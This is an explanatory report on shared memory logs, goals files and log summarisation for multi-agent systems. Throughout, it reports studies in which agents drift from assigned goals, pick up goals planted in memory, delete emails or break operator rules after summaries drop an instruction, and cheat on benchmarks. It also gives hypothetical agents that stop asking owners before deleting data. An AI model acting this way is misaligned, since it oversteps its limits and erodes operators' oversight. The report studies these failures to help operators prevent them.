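Anthropic's experiments in November 2026 tested how much models benefit from notes and from instructions about what to write. 机器之心 reports that in the Pokémon game, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it met. After about 10,000 steps it had 413 files in 225 folders and one of the badges that mark progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, a summary file above them, and four badges. It left out anything the screen would show, such as the player's money, and kept plans, routes and rules it had tested.

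Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date, and it spent more and more effort on them. It once created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 is far more capable, so tidier notes can't explain the whole gap in badges. But stale notes can do harm by themselves. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a study in which an agent that could only add to its memory scored 0.21 once facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

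A database test more closely resembled the use of a lessons file. The agent answered a series of questions, each in a new session, by querying a database. After each question, it learned the correct answer and could write a note for later sessions. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026) reports that notes raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

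The models differed in how far they checked a lesson before relying on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why it had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. In most of its entries, Opus 5 wrote down a rule and explained how it knew the rule was right. That is encouraging, but the models had a correct answer to check against after every question, and there is no such answer for a lesson about asking permission.

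Anthropic also tested specific instructions one at a time, and when told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of having notes. A likely reason is that later questions depended on the answers and rules that had worked. This is a reason not to rely on a mistake log alone, which would also leave out every time an owner replied promptly.

Weaker models needed more direction. Sonnet 4.6 often ignored its notes. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its explanations. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only a brief instruction to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. Anthropic therefore chose not to make entries compulsory for these models, but it based that choice only on task scores.

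### The case for requiring entries

If writing is optional, some agents never do it. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes tests of three agent systems on Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which small grid puzzles come back after a gap with new inputs, so an agent can save effort by keeping what it worked out. One of the systems never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. The agents saved almost no effort when they chose what to keep, but when told to keep one runnable program per puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved.

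That result supports requiring agents to keep something specific more than it supports requiring them to reflect. One of the systems loaded its saved notes on nearly every return to a puzzle, but the notes held general advice and didn't reduce its effort. It solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 returns where the notes named that puzzle, compared with 81% of the other 129. The notes may not have caused the difference, since harder puzzles could have prompted more of them.

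The strongest reason to require every agent to write is that rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a certain kind of data loss happens four times a year, and agents report one mistake in four when reporting is optional. The chance that none of the four losses reaches the log is 0.75^4, or about 32%. If a requirement raised reporting to nine in ten, the chance would fall to one in 10,000. Searching session transcripts later may be a poor substitute. *Agentics* (theahura, 2026), a software developer's report, found little benefit in mining transcripts automatically unless a person was involved.

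Requiring agents to write entries can also correct the tendency towards looser rules, if they have to record uneventful cases as well. After each request to an owner, an agent could note how long the reply took and what the owner decided, and enter "no lesson" if it learned nothing. Suppose that after 1,000 requests the log contains 50 slow replies and 30 refusals. The operator then knows that owners replied in good time to 95% of requests, and can check the 30 refusals to find out what the agents would have deleted.

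## Requiring agents to state their goals

An operator can use server records to show that a lesson in the shared log is wrong. For example, if an entry gives the usual reply time as 40 minutes, the operator can look up how long owners took to reply. But the line "resolve urgent faults without delay" in the goals file is neither true nor false, so the operator can only compare it with the charter.

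A goal can also change what agents do without changing their beliefs about the facts. In the earlier frozen-database example, if a goals file raised *G*, the value of restoring the service sooner, from 10 to 25, *G* would exceed the expected loss of 20. The agent would then restart at once, with the same beliefs about the backup. The same goal might also lead it to rush a security update, a kind of job the agent that wrote the goal may never have handled.

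### Who writes the goals file

The operator can write the goals file and give agents read-only access, have agents restate the goals in their own words, or let them add their own goals.

If only the operator writes the file, its wording can't drift. But the operator has to notice when a goal goes out of date, and learns nothing about how agents understand the goal.

Restating a goal can expose a misunderstanding before it does harm. For example, an agent that restates "ask the owner before deleting data" as "ask before deleting customer data" may not ask about backups. A condition is more likely to be lost when agents restate each other's versions instead of the operator's original. Suppose each restatement has a 98% chance of keeping a condition. If every agent restates the original, about 98% of them will keep it. If each agent restates the previous agent's version, and nobody puts a lost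 condition back, the chance that it survives 50 restatements is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

Agents that can add goals may spot useful work that the operator missed, such as asking owners in advance which backups they can spare. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes limits on such additions. It ranks goals in five layers, from highest to lowest: fixed safety rules, the system's founding mission, the owner's goal, improvement goals drawn from experience, and the current task. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but not override it. An agent can adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, is reversible, and has both a measurable test of success and a time or budget limit. "Resolve urgent faults without delay" would fail, if only because it has no such test or limit. "By Friday, ask the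 owners of the ten fullest disks which backups they can spare" would probably pass.

The scope of a new goal also matters. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system in which a lasting goal can apply to everyone, an organisation, a team or a single agent. The system keeps an audit record when agents create, update or abandon session goals. Goals without an owner are visible to every agent. In a shared log with that default, a goal that one agent left unassigned would reach the whole group.

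### How goals change

When an agent states its goal, it can leave out a condition without making the sentence look incomplete. "Restore services quickly, but ask the owner before deleting data" becomes "restore services quickly", which is still a sensible goal and consistent with the charter. Agents lose conditions in a similar way when they summarize their own context to make room for more work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the first summary on one software benchmark omitted an average of about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and later summaries omitted more.

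Agents can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it has served its purpose. Suppose an agent clears a disk to get a service running and then records "keep disks below 80% full" as a goal. Later agents may delete backups to stay under that limit, even when no service needs the space. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure within a single task, in which a verifying agent puts its own role first and rejects results that already meet the overall goal.

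Sociologists call this goal displacement. In an account of bureaucracy first published in 1940, Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how officials who must reliably follow rules come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, and then can't adapt to cases nobody imagined when the rules were written. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Byrd's expedition then took him to Antarctica, on a ship carrying the American flag, to a base called Little America on land under an American claim. The naturalisation bureau said it couldn't assume that Little America was American soil, so it counted him as out of the country and refused him his papers.

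The bureau presumably wanted evidence of a real tie to the United States, and Balchen had spent his absence working for an American expedition. A maintenance agent could make the same mistake by waiting for an owner's permission to empty a cache during an outage. Merton attributed much of the officials' rigidity to promotion by seniority, pensions and pride in their craft, none of which applies to agents. But a goals file can make an agent just as rigid if it gives a rule without the reason for it.

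Outside interests can also displace goals. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) described how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, gave local farming interests a say in its decisions to win their support and ended up adopting some of their aims. If most of a collective's jobs come from one impatient department, its agents could fill the goals file with that department's priorities.

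The third kind of change replaces an aim with something easier to count. A charter might ask agents to keep services reliable and data safe. An agent that has to state a goal may write "keep average repair time under 30 minutes". If asking an owner takes 20 of those minutes, the easiest way to lower the average is to stop asking. Sociologists have long studied the displacement of intangible goals, as in Warner and Havens's *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (1968).

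Workshops for blind people faced this kind of choice in the 1920s. A history from the American Foundation for the Blind recounts a long dispute over whether a workshop should train people for ordinary jobs, support itself as a factory or provide a social service. A manager can count sales every week, but it takes much longer to learn whether training has changed someone's life. A workshop that must support itself also has a reason to keep its most productive workers, who are probably the most ready to leave for other jobs.

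Rewards can change the working goal even if the written one stays the same. Kerr (1975) pointed out that American voters hope candidates will explain where the money for their plans will come from, but withhold support from those who do. Candidates therefore keep to goals that sound good. If a curator keeps the advice of whichever agents finish fastest, the collective will in practice pursue speed, even if the goals file lists data safety first.

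### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments on goal drift in language-model agents mostly test whether an agent keeps to a goal that someone else gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt assigned one goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The models then read news articles and stakeholder emails in favour of a competing goal, such as profit, but were never directly told to switch goals.

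The drift score was the drop, under the pressure, in the share of available money that agents put into stocks that suited their assigned goal. A drop from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. Each score was an average of 20 runs.

A more forceful prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely nearly eliminated this drift. Few operators could write a charter like that, because they want agents to both restore services and protect data.

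Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents would keep pursuing a temporary goal after it ended. They told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its instructions almost perfectly after 64. Across the models, agents were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones. A maintenance agent might similarly stop deleting backups once a disk had space but forget to restart the backup schedule it had paused.

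Distance from the original instruction explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single piece of text, most models drifted far less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. These results suggest that agents copy the pattern of what came before, although most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

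If agents copy patterns, they might copy another agent's. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested this with the same fund. The researchers took newer models that had resisted the pressure on their own, gave them the 30-step history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted, and ran them for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

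How well a model followed the system prompt in a simpler test didn't predict whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, yet it inherited the drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user in that test, but they switched goals reliably when the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that follows the charter in a short test will also resist a log full of bad precedents.

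The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from the inherited history. Each test had only 10 runs with the fund and five in the emergency room, and the models date from 2025. The agents also inherited a full record of actions. A short entry in a goals file might have less influence because it contains fewer examples to copy, or more because it looks like an instruction.

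Goals can also pass between agents through memory. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that later agents sometimes adopted goals that an earlier agent had written to memory. The researchers had made the earlier agents misaligned on purpose, so the finding doesn't show how often ordinary agents would write such goals.

Agents can stop following a goals file even when only the operator writes it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in AGENTS.md, the kind of standing-instructions file that OpenClaw uses. They then gave three models 12 coding tasks in a row. In one condition, the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code favoured security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security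 and the comments favoured speed, it rarely drifted.

In most of their tests, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards security and privacy, which they already seemed to favour. Arike and colleagues similarly found that messages worked better when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest. So an entry about customers who suffered during an outage might do more to weaken the rule about asking owners than a complaint that asking is slow. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy when comments argued that complete user records were more useful.

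Newer models keep to a single task very well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over several hours, during which their context was shortened several times. An AI reviewer judged that between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 still served the assigned task. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end, but mostly because it was working on approved additions.

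That is good evidence that long-running agents don't simply forget what they are doing. It is weaker evidence that they respect limits, because in the few real violations, agents broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding those violations raised Kimi K3's score from 96.1% to 99.3%. "Ask the owner before deleting data" is also an instruction about how to work, and an agent could break it while staying entirely on task.

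### What a stated goal can reveal

A goals file lets the operator see some changes before they do damage. If an agent adds "resolve urgent faults without delay", the operator can compare the line with the charter that day, perhaps before any agent has acted without asking an owner. Without the file, the same change might be spread across 40 entries about slow replies, none of which looks like a new goal.

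Some evidence suggests that agents' reports of their goals are informative. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run, in a setting that combined a temporary goal with pressure to keep pursuing it. Models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs.

But an agent can state the right goal and still act on another, which is the gap between espoused theory and theory-in-use. Several models in *Inherited Goal Drift* did exactly that. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found a similar gap after correcting a file. An agent started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who liked speed and confidence.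 Another model scored how strongly its answers showed the new style. The score was 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, it fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used five tasks and one model family. In a follow-up with two models, answers also stayed different after the description was restored, but the results didn't show whether the memories had preserved the old style or whether any extra text would have altered the answers. Still, behaviour may not return to normal if an operator corrects a goals file but leaves the lessons file alone.

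A stated goal that conflicts with the charter is therefore a good reason to investigate, but agreement with the charter is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The file is more useful if the operator asks agents how they would handle specific trade-offs. Almost any agent could write "protect data and restore services quickly", whatever it does in practice. A statement such as "During an outage, wait up to 60 minutes for the owner before escalating to the operator, and don't delete anything meanwhile" is much easier to compare with the charter. The operator can also test whether the agent follows it by setting up an outage in which the owner takes 50 minutes to reply.

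## Summarising and rewriting the log

A curator could save space by shortening "wait up to 60 minutes for the owner, then escalate to the operator, and don't delete anything meanwhile" to "escalate if the owner is slow", which drops the time limit and the ban on deleting. If another curator later merges the shortened entry with two entries about urgent faults, an agent reading the result can't tell there was ever a ban.

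### Why the log has to get shorter

The 50 maintenance agents write 1,000 entries a day. If an entry averages 60 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the log grows by 60,000 tokens a day and fills a context window of a million tokens in 17 days, leaving no room for the task. Cost becomes a problem sooner, because on day ten each of the day's 1,000 sessions would load 600,000 tokens before starting work. A long log can also make agents worse at following instructions. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that Anthropic gives this as a reason to keep pruning what every session loads.

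The simplest policy is to append entries and never change them. This keeps the wording intact until the file gets too long and the operator has to cut something, usually the oldest part. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) contrasts such fixed rules, which keep or drop text by its type and position, with summaries. A summary is a prediction about what the agent will need later. Cutting the oldest text involves no such prediction, so it removes early warnings however important they are.

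With a rolling summary, a model reads the current log and the new entries and writes a complete replacement. Every sentence passes through the model each time, even those that nobody wanted to change. With itemised edits, as in the numbered list that Zhao and colleagues used, the model adds, changes or deletes single entries and leaves the wording of the others unchanged. In offline consolidation, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", a model reorganises the whole store between sessions and can consult the transcripts of the original work.

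| Method | What the curator works from | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Appending, then cutting the oldest part | Nothing, since a fixed rule decides | Early entries, whatever their importance |
| Rolling summary | The last summary and the new entries | Conditions, doubts and sources, a few more each time |
| Itemised edits | Single entries | The same things, but only in entries that it edits or merges |
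| Offline consolidation | The store and the original transcripts | Whatever the curator doesn't check against the transcripts |

A rolling summary can fail in a single rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite an agent's accumulated advice after each step of training on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no accumulated advice. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

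The paper's own system uses itemised edits. One model works out the lessons and another turns them into small changes, which ordinary software merges into the list, so no model rewrites the whole list. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. Itemised edits should prevent a sudden collapse, although an edit can still remove the words "if the owner agrees" from an item. Measuring accuracy would reveal a collapse like the one at step 61, but probably not a rewrite that dropped only a rule about permission.

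### Conditions, doubts and sources

Different originals can shrink to the same short text. *KVMem* (2026) puts this formally: if *C* is the shortening step, there can be two histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ with

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂)

and a model that has only the short text can't tell which history it came from. "Asking owners delays urgent work" could be the summary of one 40-minute wait or of 200 waits across every department. A larger space for the summary makes such cases rarer, but only someone who knew what future tasks would need could rule them out.

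Conditions are especially likely to be lost when a log is summarised. Zahn and Chana observe in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) that summarising favours broad patterns, so exact values, edge cases and exceptions to rules are lost first. Limits often consist almost entirely of these details. For example, in "restart the database, except during the nightly export", only the exception protects data.

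Expressions of doubt take up space without adding advice, so a curator has a reason to cut them too. "Clearing the cache may have helped" can become "clearing the cache helped" and then "clear the cache to fix this fault". Claims in the AI Village, a public experiment with long-running agents, grew stronger in a similar way. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that after a summary, agents treat the summarising model's inferences as facts, just as they treat what the environment established. The researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. They looked only at failures, so the figure shows that agents act on these entries but not how often doing so goes wrong.

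Losing the sources makes the other losses harder to repair. If five agents log that they waited for the same owner one morning, a curator might merge their entries into "five agents report slow owners". Without the owner's name and the times, readers can't tell that this was one incident. A later curator also can't restore a missing condition or doubt unless the merged entry still points to the original ones.

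### Rules that disappear in a summary

The best evidence on lost rules comes from compaction, in which an agent that is running out of context replaces its session history with a summary. Anthropic treats compaction as separate from memory notes, as 杨 explains, and none of the experiments described here compacted a shared log. But summarising a shared log is much the same task as summarising a session, because in both the model must shorten a text for a reader who won't see the original.

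In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the session reached 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did so afterwards in 30.

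The instruction to wait survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the next message, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because the summary had also changed the task. In one session, "suggest deletions" had become a job of deleting promotional emails and spam. Tallam's agent likewise kept most of its new style after its original description was restored, so putting a lost line back into a log may not be enough if the entries around it still read as though the line didn't exist.

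In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions of this kind in long records of chats, tool use and web research. The summarising methods kept 17% of them on average, a figure that includes two crude methods that kept none and some fairly small models. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material. Models also kept far more when the texts were shorter, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of records.

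Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" and a later request that would break it. With the full history in view, no model ever broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so 30% of the time. When the rule survived in the summary, the violation rate was 0%, and when it didn't, the rate was 38%. (That comparison also includes sessions with text planted by an attacker.)

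Chen then checked that the missing rule was the cause. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given a long, unshortened history, so length alone wasn't the cause. With a summary that left the rule out, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. As Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

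In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software doesn't summarise. When the rule was a memory entry, violations rose by 45 percentage points. Keeping the charter in the system prompt therefore protects its wording from the curator. Limits that exist only in the log don't have this protection, and these may be the ones that agents learned from real accidents, such as "don't restart this database during the export".

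Violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. An operator who tests a curator only with obvious safety rules would greatly underestimate the increase in violations of organisation-specific rules.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that repeated summaries lost more and more of the three rules against cheating. About one was missing at the first summary, an average of 1.9 by the tenth and 2.7 by the thirtieth, even though the instructions for summarising explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. The missing rules didn't explain the cheating in these runs, because it had begun before the first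 summary.

The same researchers looked at 269 instructions that people had given coding agents in real sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without knowing the limits, even though it needs them to do the work correctly. An agent can also work out what it was building from the files it has already written, but it can't learn from those files that someone told it to ask first.

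### Checking notes against the transcripts

A curator can do better with more than the log to work from. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for its consolidation feature, describes a job that reads a memory store together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store. The job merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds insights from the transcripts. It leaves the old store untouched, so an operator can compare the two and discard the new one.

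In Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* experiments, Claude once recorded a building near Mt. Moon on the wrong side of the mountain. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a developer's notes on the feature, describes how the model then kept falling off the same ledge. During consolidation, the model compared the note with the transcript and corrected it. The run with the corrected note reached the next city at action 1,935. Neither the run with the false note nor a run with no memory got past the mountain.

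This shows that rewriting a log doesn't always make it worse, though it is only one case in a game. The rewrite worked because the transcript recorded where the building was. An agent could likewise use a transcript of the delayed repair to correct an entry that overstated the wait, but the transcript couldn't show whether the wait was worth it.

In a much larger experiment, agents turned about 350,000 internal company documents into linked reference pages over 128 sessions. Accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%, according to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026). So a store can improve over many rounds of rewriting, at least when the curator can keep returning to the original documents.

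*Claude Managed Agents Dreams* also describes another test, in which the instructions to the curator made a large difference. Several agents wrote to one file at the same time and overwrote one another's work, so the file kept only 41 of 57 facts about contracts. With new instructions to make one page per contract and quote the terms exactly, the store kept all 57. An operator could also ask for conditions to be quoted exactly, so that "wait up to 60 minutes" stays word for word even when the text around it changes.

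Two features of Anthropic's version would cause trouble for a log that contains rules. One job can read at most 100 transcripts, and the maintenance agents produce 1,000 a day, so a single nightly job would check the log against at most a tenth of the day's work. The job also replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, which is usually right for a fact such as a backup schedule but can be wrong for a rule. If "ask the owner first" dates from March and "don't wait for owners during urgent faults" from May, a curator that prefers the newest entry would keep the looser rule, even though it has no more authority than the earlier one.

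### Chains of models that rewrite one another

When a curator works only from the previous version, the log resembles a game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. Psychologists have used this design since the 1930s to study how stories change as people retell them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models. A model received an instruction and a human-written text, and its output became the input for a fresh copy of the same model, for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains.

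The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. After each step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity of tone, reading difficulty (the years of schooling a reader would need), and length in characters.

They wanted to know whether chains that began with very different texts ended up in the same place, which they call an attractor. For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicted the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

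final = *I* + *s* × initial

If the slope *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains move the value towards a fixed point at *I* / (1 − *s*), where *I* is the intercept. This fixed point is the attractor's position, and 1 − *s* is its strength. Suppose *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for difficulty. A text that needs 15 years of schooling comes out at 11 after one chain and 10.2 after a second, while a text that needs 5 years comes out at 9 and then 9.8. Both values approach 10, and the strength is 0.8. With a strength near zero, each text would largely keep its starting value.

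Every combination had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. A further experiment varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, and more freedom again led to a stronger pull. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and soon fell to almost nothing. The result of one step was often a poor predictor of the result after 50 steps, so an operator who finds a single rewrite faithful has learned little about how the log will end up.

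A curator told to merge duplicates without changing their meaning is doing something close to rephrasing. One told to "draw out the main lessons" has more freedom, so its log would probably move faster towards whatever the model tends to write. This is an inference, because Perez and colleagues measured tone and style, not rules, and used models from 2023 and 2024 such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Mohamed and colleagues (2025) later also found, in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, that distortion accumulated along chains of translations, and that careful prompting reduced it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports a growing loss of rules in 2026 models, which is closer to the case of a log.

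### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result about an idealised chain of learners. Each learner starts with a prior probability *p*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h* about the rule behind the data it will see. It then sees data *d* that the previous learner produced, such as a set of sentences, and updates these to posterior probabilities *p*(*h* | *d*). The learner picks one hypothesis at random, where each hypothesis's chance of being picked equals its posterior probability, and uses it to produce new data for the next learner.

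The probability that a learner with hypothesis *h* leads the next one to hypothesis *h*′ is

*T*(*h*′ | *h*) = Σ_d *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d* | *h*)

Now suppose that hypotheses in one generation occur exactly as often as the prior predicts. In the next generation, the share of learners with *h*′ is

Σ_h *T*(*h*′ | *h*) *p*(*h*) = Σ_d *p*(*h*′ | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*′)

so the prior reproduces itself. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain converges on the prior from any starting point. After enough generations, the first learner's data make no difference, and the chain reflects only what the learners expected before they saw any. Learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis, instead of picking at random, can exaggerate the prior.

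The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, correctly understand how the data were produced, and see only the previous learner's output. A shared log does not meet the last assumption, because agents load the unchanged charter in every session and get new evidence from the servers, and a curator may have the transcripts. These sources should keep the log closer to the truth than the proof suggests, although some of the new evidence comes from agents that the log has already influenced. A model upgrade also changes the prior. A language model may not even have a prior in this sense, which is one reason why Perez and colleagues estimated attractors directly from the texts. For a log, the theorem is best read as a warning about a curator that rewrites its own summaries and never looks at anything else.

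### A two-state example

Suppose every entry about deleting data is either strict ("ask the owner first") or loose ("ask the owner if there's time"). At each rewrite, the curator turns 4% of strict entries loose and 1% of loose entries strict. If *x*ₙ is the share of loose entries after *n* rewrites, then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + 0.04(1 − *x*ₙ) − 0.01*x*ₙ

and from an all-strict start,

*x*ₙ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

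After 14 rewrites, or two weeks of nightly consolidation, 41% of the entries are loose. The share passes half at the 20th rewrite and levels off at 80%. At that point, each rewrite turns 4% of the strict entries loose and 1% of the loose entries strict, and both amount to 0.8% of the log. In Griffiths and Kalish's terms, the curator behaves like a learner whose prior gives "loose" a probability of 80%.

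The rates are invented, but the long-run share depends only on their ratio. A more careful curator that makes both kinds of change half as often takes about twice as long to get there and still ends at 80%:

| Rewrites | One curator, 4% and 1% | A more careful one, 2% and 0.5% | Two curators with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 24% | 13% | 15% |
| 14 | 41% | 24% | 26% |
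| 30 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| 60 | 76% | 62% | 48% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% | 50% |

As with restated goals, errors don't build up if the curator works from the originals each time. About 4% of entries would then be loose after any number of rewrites. If the operator instead restored a random tenth of the entries to their original wording after every rewrite, about 25% would be loose in the long run, rather than 80%. The calculation assumes that strict and loose entries are equally likely to stay in the log.

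### One model as every curator

The last column of the table assumes that each entry goes at random to one of two curators. One makes the 4% and 1% changes, and the other makes them with the rates swapped. On average they change 2.5% of entries in each direction, so their biases partly cancel. If an operator uses the same model for every rewrite, its bias isn't offset, because the model tends to make the same kind of change every night.

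Small errors add up much faster when they all push in the same direction than when their directions are random. If each of 100 rewrites moved a log by one point in a random direction, the log would typically end about 10 points from where it began, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of rewrites. If all 100 moved it the same way, it would end 100 points away.

Models differ in how they rewrite text. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. In one test, Chen had three models write summaries and then gave each summary to all three as agents. The agents broke the rule 7% to 13% of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1, and 33% to 93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.1 broke it 7% of the time with its own summaries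 and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. The choice of summarising model therefore affected behaviour more than the choice of agent did, so an operator who carefully tests the agents but picks the cheapest available model to tidy the log leaves the more influential model untested.

Using several models as curators would help only if they have different biases, and they may share the same bias on rules about permission. DeepSeek and Claude come from different companies, but both often left the rule out. If a second model also loosens 4% of strict entries and tightens 1% of loose ones, the long-run share of loose entries would stay at 80%. The operator can compare candidates by giving each one the same 500 strict and 500 loose entries to rewrite and counting how many change in each direction.

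## Requiring every agent to read the log

A log entry can affect a task only if the agent doing the task reads it. When reading is optional, some entries go unread. Requiring every agent to read the whole log increases both the benefit of useful entries and the damage from bad ones.

### Records without readers

The simulation *TerraLingua* (2026) includes a comparison version in which agents can write short texts, called "artifacts", but nobody can see them afterwards. Artifacts include notes about food and offers to share energy. In the normal version, an agent that reaches an artifact can read, change or extend it. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they need food to survive, live for at most 100 time steps and can have offspring. The researchers ran each version five times and had a separate language model analyse the records.

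When agents could read the artifacts, they built on one another's texts. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 175 steps, and one family of artifacts grew from notes about first meetings into a detailed plan for sharing energy. When agents couldn't read the artifacts, lines of descent stayed short and the texts were simpler. Groups also had less collective memory and division of labour than in any other version. An agent can't extend a text it can't see, so short lines of descent were almost inevitable. The weaker division of labour is better evidence that reading mattered.

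By contrast, the analysing model found cultural norms most often in the version where artifacts were invisible but agents could still message their neighbours. The researchers suspect that these norms didn't last, but a count of norms can't confirm this. Populations also survived longer without readable artifacts, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671, probably because agents had less to take in. When agents saw their last 20 time steps instead of only the latest one, survival fell to 755. Reading clearly has a downside, although the agents ran on a fairly small model and larger ones may cope better.

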